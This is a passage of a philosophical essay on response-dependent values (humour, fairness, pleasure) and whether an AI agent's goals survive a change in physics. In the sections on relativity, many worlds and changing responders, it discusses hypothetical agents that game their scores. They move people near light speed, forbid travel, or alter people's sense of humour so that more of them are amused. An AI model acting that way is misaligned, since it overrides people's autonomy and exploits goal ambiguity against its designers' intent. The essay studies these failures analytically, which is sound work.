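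McDowell thinks it is a mistake to look for a standard outside humour. He calls amusement and the comic "siblings", since neither comes first and people learn to recognise both together. To decide whose sense of humour is better, people have to start from their own understanding of what is really funny and criticise it piece by piece. He admits that they might not get far, and that anyone whose taste was judged worse could accuse them of fraud.

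On this account, premise 2 of the argument from responses is therefore not true of "funny", because whether the concept applies depends on merit as well as on responses and their causes. Premise 3 can't make up for this, because a new physics has to allow for everyone's laughter and amusement but doesn't have to determine which of it was merited.

The conclusion may still be true. Nobody thought merit was made of atoms, so physicists can't discover that it is made of something else. McDowell finds it plausible that the world as natural science describes it contains no instances of the comic, but he doesn't infer that nothing is funny, because he sees no reason to think science lists all the facts. If he is right, future physics will leave out funniness, as present physics does, without showing that nothing is funny. Kripke's pain was safe from changes in physics for the same reason, and was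 equally hard for an agent to find in its model. The remaining threat is philosophical: López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argues that on one reading McDowell's comparison with colour establishes that values are real but fails to answer Mackie, while on the other it answers Mackie but puts the reality of values in doubt.

In 2012, Michael Watkins and James Shelley questioned whether aesthetic value depends on responses at all. Watkins also defends the view that colours are independent of our experience. They argued that philosophers accept the dependence partly because they mistakenly think nothing else can explain why aesthetic value is so closely connected to human beings. Their objection goes further than the problem about merit. On the merit account of beauty, a painting is still beautiful because a certain response fits it, while Watkins and Shelley would say that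 philosophers never justified explaining beauty by the response. King's difficulty concerns particular works. A novel may be good because it is insightful or changes how readers see things, and it is not obvious that any feeling in the reader explains why insight is good. If these critics are right, "beautiful" and "insightful" might still survive a change in physics, but people's responses would not be the reason.

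### Fairness as what people disapprove of

Fairness is a harder case than funniness because people who disagree about it rarely attribute their disagreement to taste. Someone who thinks two workers deserve equal pay for equal work doesn't add that others may reasonably prefer unequal pay, as they might prefer a different comedian.

Moral sentimentalists nevertheless explain moral concepts by our emotions, with an argument much like Shoemaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who wrote in 2007 that immoral acts are a "hodgepodge" that includes lying, stealing, polluting and vandalising, and asked what they have in common other than that "we frown on all of them". One could make a similar list of unfair acts that are physically as different as a ketchup bottle and *A Modest Proposal*: a shopper jumps a queue, a referee takes a bribe, a parent gives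 one child all the cake, and an employer pays a woman less than a man for the same job.

In *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, Koons (2003) asks which emotion is supposed to determine whether an act is wrong. He recalls a Tibetan monk who survived an attack in which Chinese soldiers killed almost everyone in his monastery. The monk felt deep sadness at the stain on the soldiers' souls. Another person might feel anger, disgust or bitterness, and Koons thinks none of these would be inappropriate. The same emotions also occur outside morality, as when people get angry at incompetence. Because no single emotion accompanies all and only wrong acts, Koons concludes that something else must make acts wrong, and that people with different temperaments react to it differently.

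A sentimentalist could replace R with a list, so that an act is wrong if it causes anger, disgust or sadness. Koons answers that incompetence would then be wrong, because it causes anger. Changing "causes" to "merits" doesn't help with this objection, since incompetence may merit anger too. Koons does accept that "merits" avoids relativism, since slavery always merited outrage, even when most people felt none.

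Prinz has a better reply than the list. He holds that blame consists of different emotions depending on who is to blame and for what. For example, when people believe that an act violates the natural order, they feel disgust if someone else did it and shame if they did it themselves. So R is a rule that assigns an emotion to each kind of offender and offence, and sadness or disgust can both count as blame in the right circumstances. This explains much of the variety that Koons describes. But the rule has to sort offences into kinds before it assigns the emotions. If one of the kinds is "unfair treatment", the theory presupposes the concept it was meant to explain. If the rule describes the offences in neutral terms, it needs a neutral description that covers the queue, the referee and the cake, and the argument began from the claim that there isn't one.

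Koons's objection largely doesn't apply to "funny", because "funny" has a single emotion of its own. D'Arms and Jacobson, who explain funniness in terms of amusement, don't extend the method to wrongness. According to Olson, they argue that Agamemnon could fittingly feel guilty for sacrificing his daughter to save his fleet's expedition, even if he morally ought to have done it. Olson replies that the act may have been right overall but wrong in one respect, and that guilt would fit that respect.

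### What people refuse in ultimatum games

If fairness depends on people's responses, it matters how similarly people respond. Economists have studied this with the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other accepts, they split it that way, and if not, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but students in industrial countries refuse about half of offers below 20%. Proposers usually offer these students between 40% and 50%.

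Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported in 2001 on games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The players didn't know who their partners were and played only once. The first player offered the second a share of a sum worth at least a day's local wages, and the second could refuse the offer. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga refused only one of 21 offers, although ten were for a fifth of the money or less. They seemed to think that being the second player was just bad luck. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people sometimes refused offers of more than half.

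In a later study of 1,762 adults from 15 populations, Henrich and colleagues asked second players to state in advance which offers they would refuse. In every population, some people were willing to give up money to punish an unequal offer, and they became more willing as the offer got worse. This tendency seems to be widely shared, but the proportion of people willing to punish varied a great deal between populations. A sentimentalist who defines an unfair offer as one that people would refuse has to say which people, and a split that was unfair in one village would be fair in another.

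However, the refusals may not all express the same response. The researchers explained the refusals in Papua New Guinea by local customs, under which accepting a large gift puts a person in debt to the giver. A player who refuses an offer of 60% to stay out of debt might not think the offer is unfair. This also illustrates what Koons calls "the myth of the innocent disposition". How people respond depends on the rules they grew up with, so we can't find out which rules are right by consulting responses that those rules have shaped.

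D'Arms doubts that resentment of a bad deal shows a concern for fairness. Capuchin monkeys will reject a piece of cucumber when the monkey in the next cage gets a grape for the same task, but D'Arms points out that an animal can be frustrated at not getting what another got without caring about equality. He would look instead for a concern about how *other* individuals are rewarded.

Nor does equal sharing show such a concern. In a bargaining game that he discusses, two players each demand a share of a cake, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. If everyone else demands half, a player who demands more gets nothing and a player who demands less gets less, so even a completely selfish player should demand half. Brian Skyrms showed that many simulated populations evolve towards this, but not all do. Suppose half the population demands one third and the other half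 demands two thirds, and players meet at random:

- *Demand one third:* always successful, so the average is 1/3.
- *Demand two thirds:* successful half the time, so the average is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.
- *Demand half:* successful only against those who demand a third, so the average is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The unequal arrangement would persist because a newcomer who wanted equal shares would do worse than everyone else, but this stability would not make it fair.

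### Fairness as a relation among claims, shares and procedures

In 2003 Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published an ultimatum experiment in which proposers could choose between only two splits. One split always gave 8 points to the proposer and 2 to the responder. The researchers varied the other split and recorded how often responders refused the 8–2 split.

| What the proposer could have offered instead | Refused 8–2 |
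|---|---|
| 5 for each player | 44% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the other player | 27% |
| Nothing else (both options were 8–2) | 18% |
| 10 for the proposer, 0 for the other player | 9% |

The refusals varied even though the shares were always the same. People were evidently reacting to how the split came about, particularly whether the proposer had passed over a more equal one. A sentimentalist can say that the proposer's choice affects how angry people get. But perhaps people get angry because they notice that the proposer has treated them unfairly, in which case the unfairness comes before the anger.

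On this rival view, fairness is a relation among people's claims, the shares they receive and the procedure that assigns the shares. The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1990 that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If there is a total T to divide, and person *i* has a claim of strength cᵢ, then

share of person i = T × cᵢ / (sum of everyone's claims)

For example, two people earn $400 from a job on which one worked 30 hours and the other 10. If hours worked determine their claims, the fair shares are $300 and $100. When a good can't be divided, such as a single kidney for two patients with equal claims, Broome recommends a lottery, which gives each patient an equal chance instead of an equal share. Broome's account also answers Prinz's question about what unfair acts have in common. The queue-jumper, the bribed referee, the parent and the employer all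 either give someone less, relative to others, than their claim warrants or deny them a proper procedure.

The formula has no term for emotions or for what things are made of, so it makes no difference how angry the two workers are. Proportions stay the same whatever the things being divided are made of, so $300 would still be three times $100 if physicists replaced their theory of matter. The relational view therefore implies that fairness doesn't depend on physics. The sentimentalist view implies this too, but on the grounds that people will go on feeling anger and disapproval whatever physicists discover.

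Scientific discoveries can still change which division is fair. If two patients with equal claims share 12 doses of a drug, each should get 6. If researchers then find that each dose does twice as much good for the second patient, an equal division of the *benefit* would give the first patient 8 doses and the second 4. Whether this is fairer depends on whether the patients have a claim to the drug or to the good it does. The formula doesn't settle that, or whether the two workers' claims depend on their hours, their needs or an agreement to split everything equally. "Claim" is an evaluative word, as "merits" is, and we can't find out how strong a claim is by measuring the drug or the workers. The Machiguenga and the students may agree that people should get what they have a claim to but disagree about whether anyone has a claim to a stranger's windfall.

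Both views also require persons. The sentimentalist needs people who can be wronged and people who disapprove, and Broome's formula requires a list of claimants. If an agent's designers specified that only beings with souls can have claims, an agent that stopped believing in souls would have an empty list. The formula would then be undefined, because it divides by the sum of everyone's claims, which would be zero. A more sensible list would name the two workers, but then the agent's model of the world must contain workers and represent the person who collects the $300 as the same person who worked the 30 hours.

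## What new physics can still change: how much, how long and in whom

A goal of increasing pleasure needs a list of subjects, just as Broome's formula needs a list of claimants, and it also needs a way to measure time. An agent that knows exactly what pleasure is still can't choose between two actions until it knows how much pleasure each would produce. One simple way to write the total is

V = Σᵢ ∫ qᵢ(t) dt

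Here qᵢ(t) is how pleasant subject *i*'s experience is at time *t*, with unpleasant experiences counting as negative. The integral adds this up over time, and the sum adds the results across subjects. If three people each feel pleasure of strength 2 for five hours, V = 3 × 2 × 5 = 30.

The argument from responses concerns *q*. The agent takes the time *t* and the list of subjects from its model of the physical world, so a new model can change the total even if the concept of pleasure stays the same. The change is harmless if every total changes by the same factor, as with the robot that gave every pleasure and pain 40% of its former weight. But new physics may raise some totals and not others.

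### Ten years aboard a fast ship

The AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an agent that maximises pleasure over time and believes in Newtonian physics, in which time passes at the same rate everywhere. He suggests that when the agent learns about relativity, it might accelerate happy people almost to the speed of light, or forbid them to move. He doesn't work out the details, but it is easy to see how either could happen.

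In relativity, a clock that moves past an observer at speed *v* runs slow by that observer's clocks, by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where *c* is the speed of light. At 0.8 of the speed of light, the factor is 1/√(1 − 0.64) = 5/3. So if the passengers on a ship travelling at that speed enjoy themselves for ten years by the ship's clock, about 16.7 years pass by clocks on Earth. The passengers notice nothing odd and live through ten years of ordinary daily life.

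Suppose that everyone enjoys one unit of pleasure per year. The agent can keep people at home or send them away on the ship.

| Case | Pleasure by the person's own clock | Pleasure by Earth's clocks |
|---|---|---|
| A 60-year life at home | 60 | 60 |
| A 60-year life aboard | 60 | 100 |
| At home until a date 50 years away on Earth | 50 | 50 |
| Aboard until the same date | 30 | 50 |

An agent that measures pleasure by Earth's clocks will send everyone into space, because it scores a life aboard at 100 and a life at home at 60. An agent that uses each person's own clock has no reason to do this. But if its designers told it to produce as much pleasure as possible in Earth's next 50 years, it will forbid travel, because passengers will have had only 30 years of pleasure by the deadline.

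Earth's clocks have no special status in relativity, so the designers might tell the agent to use clocks at rest relative to itself. The agent could then raise its score without helping anyone, just by travelling away from Earth at 0.8 times the speed of light. By its clocks, every 60-year life on Earth would last 100 years.

Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, points out that relativity still allows a pain to have an objective duration. This is its proper time, the time an ideal clock travelling with the sufferer would measure. Observers in relative motion disagree about how much time passes between the pain's start and end, but they agree on what the sufferer's clock showed.

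Proper time seems the right choice because a passenger's pulse, thoughts and pleasures all keep pace with the ship's clock. But the old goal did not imply this choice. In Newtonian physics, the time aboard and the time on Earth were the same quantity, so the designers had no reason to say which they meant. They would have to tell the agent to measure time as it passes for the subject, or hope that it worked this out.

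### Whether a pain lasts as long as it feels

If the passenger's clock matters because experience keeps pace with it, perhaps the agent should measure how long the experience *feels*. Duration would then depend on the responder, as pleasantness does, and a new theory of time could not change it.

The choice could make a great difference. People see a light as steady once it flickers more than about 60 times a second, while honeybees and flies can detect flickers of 200 to 350 a second. An hour may therefore contain more experience for a bee than for a person. A digital mind might fit several human lifetimes of experience into a few hours.

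Mogensen argues that nobody has explained felt duration in a way that makes it matter in itself. He sets aside mere beliefs about time, since someone in pain for six minutes is no better off for believing it was five. He then examines two accounts of the remaining candidate, the feeling that time is passing slowly.

Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips think that people compare the speed of outside events with the speed of their own thoughts, so the world seems to slow down when their thoughts race in an accident. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop. Mogensen finds this explanation of the feeling plausible, but he doesn't see why faster thoughts alongside a pain should make the pain worse. They might make it more intense, but that would be a change in *q*.

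On the other account, from Carla Merino-Rajme, consciousness comes in separate frames, like a film, and each frame feels equally long. A pain that fills more frames would then feel longer. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience seems possible. Such a mind would have no number of frames, or one, or infinitely many, and each option gives absurd results when we compare its pain with ours.

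He considers a version in which people are briefly unconscious between frames. Adding frames would then fill the gaps with pain, which would be worse. If each frame lasted 40 milliseconds and each gap 10, filling every gap would make the pain at most 50/40 = 1.25 times as bad. The pain would be worse because it filled more clock time, so clock time would still be what mattered.

Many people find a different example more persuasive. Tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, and after her death engineers use the recordings to simulate her life on computers. One simulation takes less than an hour and another takes decades. If the simulations are conscious, each simulated Simone has the same experiences in the same order, and none can tell how fast her computer is running. Their lives seem equally good.

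Mogensen replies that we can't compare two runs moment by moment without deciding which moments correspond. If we match them by the clock, the experiences differ greatly. If we match them by how far Simone has got in her life, we have assumed that felt time is what counts. We also can't allow just any matching. If a mind feels a constant pain and remembers nothing beyond the last few milliseconds, we can pair each moment *t* of a one-second pain with moment 2*t* of a two-second pain. The mind could never tell the paired moments apart, but two seconds of pain still seem worse than one.

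Whether an agent measures pleasure by felt time or clock time would affect how it used a computer. Over 80 years, it could simulate one happy 80-year life at normal speed or, with faster hardware, a million such lives one after another. If the agent counts felt time, the million lives are worth a million times as much. If it counts clock time, both plans produce 80 years of pleasure, so it has no reason to buy the faster hardware.

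Mogensen admits that the intuition in favour of felt time is hard to give up, and his case is only as strong as his survey of the available accounts. He also takes seriously the possibility that neither measure is fundamental, and that longer pains are worse because of some deeper property that usually accompanies duration. In that case *t* doesn't belong in the formula, but nobody has said what should replace it. If clock time is the right measure, the goal contains a physical quantity, and another revolution in the physics of time could cause the same problem as relativity.

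### Two brains in the same state

The number of subjects can be as uncertain as the duration. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same painful state have two pains or one. If there are two, a view he calls Duplication, an agent should count every physical system that is having an experience. If there is only one, a view he calls Unification, the agent should count each kind of experience once, however many systems have it.

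Bostrom defends Duplication. Unification implies that copying a brain in agony adds no pain to the world, which he finds hard to believe. Unification also makes ethics depend on cosmology. The universe may well be infinite, and in an infinite universe random processes would almost certainly produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere. If Unification were true, nobody in such a universe could cause or prevent any pain, because every kind of pain would exist whatever anyone did. An agent that accepted Unification and then learned that the universe was infinite would have to rank all its actions equally, although it had learned nothing new about pain.

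Duplication avoids that result, but simply adding up pains is still a problem in an infinite universe. If there are infinitely many equal pains elsewhere, the total is infinite whether or not the agent treats a patient. The agent would have to compare the differences its actions make instead of the totals.

Bostrom also gives a non-ethical argument for counting identical experiences separately. When astronomers measure the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, nearly all of them observe a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few deluded observers will see 3.1 instead. We trust our reading because such errors are rare, but if identical experiences counted only once, we couldn't call those errors rare.

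Even if Duplication is true, it can be unclear when one experience becomes two. Bostrom imagines a conscious computer built from copper wires. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation down the middle of every wire and component, then pulls the halves apart to make two computers running the same program. In his view, the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, although no current was crossing the middle. Until then, current could have crossed if something had blocked one side, so the halves were still working as one machine.

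Bostrom then considers a computer with unreliable parts that, by luck, runs the program without an error. If the parts were completely random, no program would be running and there would be no experience. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience vanishes at some exact degree of unreliability, and suggests that its quantity falls gradually. A machine might have 0.85 of a pain, which would feel exactly like a whole one. There would be less pain only in the way that there is less when one person suffers than when two do. Someone could understand perfectly what pain is and still not know whether to count the machine's pain as 1 or 0.85 when adding up the total.

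### Pleasure in branching worlds

Hugh Everett proposed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics in 1957. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality with its own copies of the people involved. If this is correct, the number of people seems to grow all the time.

Suppose, unrealistically, that the world splits into two equal branches once a day. After ten days there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches. An agent can give a patient an hour of relief today or one minute of relief ten days from now. If it counts every branch in full, the minute is worth 1,024 minutes and the hour only 60, so it makes the patient wait. In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, Vinding gives reasons to doubt that such considerations outweigh everything else, though he observes that they seem to at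 first, even for someone who thinks the many-worlds interpretation is probably false.

The usual remedy is to weight the branches. Quantum mechanics assigns each branch a number called an amplitude, and the square of its size gives the branch's weight. The weights add up to 1, and under the Born rule they are the probabilities physicists use to predict experiments. Hilary Greaves argues in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* that people should care about their future branches in proportion to these weights. The postponed minute is then worth 1,024 × 1/1,024 = 1 minute, and the patient gets the hour today.

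The table applies each rule to one pleasure worth 10.

| What happens | What the agent adds up | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A second computer runs an exact copy | Each kind of experience, once (Unification) | 10 |
| A second computer runs an exact copy | Each system having the experience (Duplication) | 20 |
| The world splits into two equal branches | Each branch in full | 20 |
| The world splits into two equal branches | Each branch times its weight | ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10 |

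David Wallace argues in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009) that counting branches is impossible, because quantum mechanics has no well-defined number of them. He adds that counting them would be irrational even if it were possible. Suppose an agent measures a particle's spin and gets a reward if the result is "up". Now suppose the agent who gets the reward then makes a second measurement, which has two outcomes and affects nobody's reward. If all branches count equally, the second measurement raises the chance of a reward from 1/2 to 2/3. Wallace thinks this measurement should make no difference, since the agent who has the reward doesn't care about it.

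That is convincing for someone deciding which gamble to take, but less so for someone who wants as much pleasure in the world as possible, because the further measurement produces another person enjoying the reward. Jacques Mallah, in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), also denies that branching is too common for an agent to take into account. He suggests that an agent might deliberately cause more branching by producing entropy faster. Wallace can still reply that there is no number of branches for such an agent to increase.

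Simon Saunders reopened that question in *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022). He asks how there can be a vast number of worlds if the number of worlds makes no sense, and proposes a way of counting that gives ratios in agreement with the Born rule. Huw Price describes a more radical alternative in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), in which neither counting nor amplitudes give branches comparative weight. An agent that took this view could still follow a rule against deliberate harm, but it would have no total to maximise.

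Even the Born weights leave practical difficulties. Adrian Kent points out in *One world versus many* (2009) that a branch with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ but a utility of −10³⁰ contributes −100,000 to the total. If there are branches with weights of 2⁻ⁿ and utilities of −3ⁿ for every large whole number *n*, each contributes −(3/2)ⁿ, and the sum has no finite value. Very unlikely disasters cause similar trouble in a single world, but an agent that accepted many worlds would have to believe that people really were suffering in the terrible branches.

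### Which systems have the response

All these sums depend on the agent being able to recognise the subjects in its model. Functionalists offer a method that seems able to survive a change in physics. They hold that a system is in pain if its parts are organised in the right way, which many of them take to mean carrying out the right computation. Even if a new theory changed what the agent believes brains are made of, the agent could still look for the same computation.

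Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that the agent would find it everywhere. Chalmers (1996) explains the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Suppose a simple program alternates between two states, A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, radiation and other influences keep changing a rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can use "A" as the name for all the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for the rest. The rock has then gone through the sequence ABABABA, as the program requires. The same method works for any program of this type, however complicated, so if pain consisted in running such a program, the rock would be in pain.

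Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, says the same of the wall behind him, which has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the word processor Wordstar. He thinks a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall but would miss the deeper problem, which is that computational states "are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics". *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* identifies three things someone has to choose: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which of its inputs and outputs matter, and what its states mean.

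In 2017, Michael Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute applied this objection to suffering in a critique of the Foundational Research Institute, which studies how to reduce suffering. A shaken bag of popcorn can be interpreted as having simulated a person being tortured, or as not having done so. Johnson argues that functionalists have no objective way to choose between these interpretations, and so can't settle their own disagreements about whether animals suffer, let alone whether digital minds do.

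Chalmers replies that the rock only happened to pass through a sequence of states. A system runs a program only if it would go from state A to state B however it had reached A, but a slight change in the rock's surroundings might have sent it into a different state. The system must also be able to follow the parts of the program that this run never reached. He concedes that these conditions are still too weak, because anything containing a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings meets them for every program that takes no input. He therefore also requires separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the system. Very few systems would meet this requirement for a program as complex as a human mind.

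Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what would have happened. One of his worries is that, if this mattered, deleting an unused section of a robot's program could change what the robot feels, even though everything that actually happens in it stays the same. If he is right, Bostrom's sheet of insulation couldn't create a second experience either, since it only blocks currents that weren't flowing. A different problem for Chalmers, raised by Shagrir, is that one physical system may run several suitable programs at once. It might then have several minds, and the agent would have to count them all.

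Brian Tomasik, who co-founded the institute that Johnson criticised, accepts more of the objection. Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, treats every physical process as a computation and consciousness as intrinsic to computation. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he agrees with Searle that computations are relative to an observer, but he thinks some interpretations are much better than others. He suggests using all of them at once:

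value of a system = Σ (value of the computation under an interpretation × weight of that interpretation)

The weights add up to 1. An interpretation gets more weight if it is simple, if the system follows it reliably, and if the system would have followed it in other circumstances. To measure simplicity, Tomasik suggests making the weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates a description of the physical system into a description of the computation.

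For example, suppose a machine has only two interpretations. On a natural one with *K* = 10, it is sorting a list of numbers, which has a value of 0. On a contorted one with *K* = 30, it is in agony, which has a value of −1,000,000. The contorted interpretation has a weight of about one in 1.05 million, so the machine's value is about −0.95. That is close to zero for one machine, but it adds up across a billion. Tomasik is willing to consider that very simple processes, which are everywhere in physics, might matter more in total than people do.

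Under this method, new physics can again affect the machine's value, because *K* depends on how the agent describes the physical system. Suppose that a new theory describes matter in different terms that happen to shorten the contorted translation by ten bits and leave the other unchanged. The contorted interpretation now has a weight of one in 1,025, and the machine's value falls from −0.95 to about −976, although neither the concept of agony nor the machine's behavior has changed.

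Tomasik compares minds with tables. Any large block of wood contains the shape of a table if someone imagines carving it out, but nobody concludes that tables and blocks are the same. Johnson would answer that it matters far more whether a monkey or a machine is suffering than whether an odd piece of furniture counts as a table. The comparison still shows that some cases can be clear even when others are borderline. Any acceptable physics must allow for people who scream when they burn their hands, and an agent with a sensible rule of interpretation will find them in its new model.

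So the argument from responses gives an agent good reason to expect that pain and pleasure will still exist after a revolution in physics, at least in people, but it doesn't show how to add them up. If one drug would relieve a patient's headache for two hours and another for only one, nearly all the rules above favour the first. But the rules give different answers when the agent compares a passenger with someone on Earth, a fast simulation with a slow one, or a patient today with many copies of that patient next week. An agent that ranks whole worlds by their total pleasure has to make such comparisons constantly.

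## What happens when the responders change

In all those sums, people's responses were fixed, but an agent can also raise its total by changing those responses. If its goal is to amuse people, it can tell better jokes or change what they find funny. The second plan doesn't require a discovery in physics, so the argument from responses doesn't protect against it.

On the simplest response-dependent account, a joke is funny if and only if it would amuse certain people in certain conditions. This leaves open which sense of humour counts if theirs changes. A rigid account uses the responses people actually have now, while a flexible one uses whatever responses they have at the time or in the situation being judged.

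### Two scores for the same comedy

Suppose an agent has to amuse 100 people. It could write better jokes, which would amuse 60 of them. Or it could alter their sense of humour, after which 95 would be sincerely amused by jokes that only 10 would find funny now.

| Plan | Flexible score | Rigid score |
|---|---|---|
| Write better jokes | 60 | 60 |
| Alter people's sense of humour | 95 | 10 |

The agent alters people if its anchor is flexible, but writes jokes if the anchor is rigid. Its designers could easily have overlooked the difference, because the two anchors give every joke the same score as long as nobody's sense of humour changes. A survey of present taste therefore couldn't show which one they meant. Before relativity, "ten years of pleasure" was ambiguous in the same way.

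López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, describes a test for what a word means in ordinary speech. The test is to imagine a situation in which the two anchors lead to different verdicts, describe it without the word, and ask whether the word applies. His example is *The Simpsons*, in a world just like ours except that people's comic sensibilities have changed so much that the show wouldn't amuse them. He thinks most of us would say the show isn't funny there, which makes "funny" flexible. He expects the same answer for "tasty", "sexy" and "cool".

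If he is right, the agent that alters people has correctly understood the word "funny". Its designers may still be horrified, because they wanted to please an audience with a particular sense of humour, and the ordinary meaning of "funny" doesn't include that restriction.

### If people approved of kicking dogs

Flexibility is much harder to accept for moral words. If an act is wrong exactly when people would disapprove of it, then kicking dogs would become right if people came to approve of it. Simon Blackburn called such conclusions absurd in 1981. Koons adds that, on a flexible account, kicking dogs is probably morally *required* in some possible worlds.

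Children seem to draw a similar distinction early. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* quotes Neil Levy's account of experiments in which children considered a boy who wears a dress to school and a child who hits another. They tended to say that the dress was all right if the teacher permitted it, even if they had first called it wrong, but they didn't say this about hitting. The experiments support the objection only indirectly, because a teacher giving permission is different from everyone's feelings changing.

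Blackburn explained moral judgements by our attitudes but denied that kicking dogs would be fine if we felt differently. In his view, someone who says it would be fine is making a moral claim, namely that our feelings make kicking dogs wrong. The claim is false, because it is the dogs' pain that makes kicking them wrong. But one could argue in the same way that sugar, not our tastebuds, makes brownies sweet, and yet "sweet" seems to vary with our taste. So Blackburn still has to explain why "wrong" and "sweet" differ.

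Vallentyne calls this the problem of "depraved reactions", and imagines a change in the atmosphere that makes people approve of torture. He sees two ways to make a flexible account less objectionable. One is to use it only for judging people from their own point of view, as we sometimes want to do. The other is to count only the responses people would have if they were better informed, more rational and more benevolent. As long as these improved responses still depend partly on what people are actually like, the account remains flexible, and some depraved reactions may still count.

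### Seasickness and petty sleaze

A rigid anchor seems to solve the problem because it uses our responses, and we don't approve of torture, even though the people in the altered atmosphere do. Philosophers debated this move in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), where Michael Smith explains what attracts people to such theories. A judgement that an act is right looks like a belief, yet it normally comes with some motivation to do the act, and beliefs alone don't seem to motivate anyone. The motivation is less mysterious if rightness consists in a connection with our own desires.

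In *Dispositional theories of value* (reprinted 1999), David Lewis proposes that values are whatever people like us would tend to value in ideal conditions, meaning when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as we can. On his account, to value something is to *desire to desire* it. López de Sa illustrates this with his own smoking. He wanted cigarettes but wanted not to want them, so he didn't value them.

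Lewis then raised the worry himself. We might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else", and it seems wrong that they would then have been values. He considered making the anchor rigid, but thought this did more to make the worry hard to express than to remove it. If we had been disposed to value sleaze, we would have used "value" just as we do now, to refer to whatever we are actually disposed to value. We would then have called sleaze a value, and by our own rule we would have been right. He had conceded at the start of the paper that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different dispositions would have made different things valuable. Vallentyne lists him as a defender of rigid anchors, while López de Sa credits him with a flexible account and adopts it.

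Lewis's point applies to the comedy agent. A rigid anchor protects people only from changes that happen after someone sets it. If an advertising campaign altered everyone's sense of humour last year, an agent built this year will preserve the altered one.

Mark Johnston doubted that vivid imagination was enough to make our responses authoritative, so he connected value with reasons instead. Roughly, something is a value if there is good reason to value it, and a consideration is a good reason if we would keep treating it as one as we learned more and reflected more critically. Vallentyne classes this account as rigid too, since it relies on how *we* would reason. The account differs from a record of what people approve of today because it allows for further thought.

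### What a rigid anchor refers to

Vallentyne argues that rigid accounts avoid the problem of depraved reactions only because they are no longer about reactions. Suppose wrong acts are those that people as they are now would disapprove of, and that these people disapprove of an act exactly when it fails to maximise happiness. The responders are fixed, so in every possible world the wrong acts are the ones that fail to maximise happiness. Vallentyne treats attributes that belong to the same things in every possible world as one attribute, so wrongness just *is* failure to maximise happiness. Our disapproval led us to this attribute, much as drinking from rivers led us to H₂O, but acts would have it whether or not anyone disapproved.

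If people disapprove of acts for more than one reason, as they probably do, Vallentyne identifies wrongness with a disjunction, such as "causes pain or breaks an agreement or deceives someone". He accepts that a philosopher who reserves the word "attribute" for natural groupings will not count this disjunction as an attribute. On that view his conclusion would not follow, but acts would still fall under the disjunction regardless of how anyone felt about them. Wrongness so understood resembles a response-enabled concept like "oval", except that Vallentyne stresses the objectivity of the result.

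A rigid account can therefore say that kicking dogs would still be wrong if we enjoyed watching it. But it doesn't show why our present disapproval should be the standard, and Koons doubts that "we" share a single response. An animal rights advocate and a meat eater might both reflect on the painless killing of an animal, with full knowledge and imagination, and still respond differently. Vallentyne can allow a middle category of acts that are neither permissible nor impermissible because the responders disagree, but he admits that the account becomes implausible if that category is too large.

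Rigid accounts also face a problem about motivation. If people came to value only sleaze, a rigid account would imply that the good things were still good, although nobody in that world would want them, however much they reflected. López de Sa concludes that rigid accounts lose the link between value and desire that made dispositional theories attractive. McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, does not see this as a problem. He expects values to move people who can recognise them. In his view, people who have lost that capacity are not a counterexample, just as people whose eyes can't distinguish wavelengths give us no reason to doubt that tomatoes are red.

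McDowell's answer suits moral values better than jokes. Suppose the 100 people's sense of humour changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the agent's standard for what is funny is rigidly anchored to their old sense of humour, the agent will keep telling the old jokes, which now bore them, and still give itself the top score.

### Storing a sense of humour

To use a rigid anchor, the designers must give the agent a way to find out how people respond now. They might record which existing jokes amuse which people, but the record would not cover a joke written next year. They might instead scan the people's brains and build a simulation that reacts to new jokes. But the scan would describe neurons or molecules in present scientific terms. If the agent later adopted a model without those categories, it would have to translate the scan, as the diamond machine had to translate "carbon". The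 agent would also need to know which state of the simulation was amusement.

A third method is to identify the responders only by date, for example as the people alive on 1 January 2027. This works more like a name than a description, and it doesn't presuppose any theory of brains. But the agent still has to locate those people in its new model and work out how they would have reacted to things they never encountered. A joke in 2060 might depend on a scandal in 2059. To find it funny, people from 2027 would have to learn about the scandal and everything that led up to it, and learning all that might change the sense of humour the agent was trying to consult, just as switching on a light to see a chameleon's colour can change the colour.

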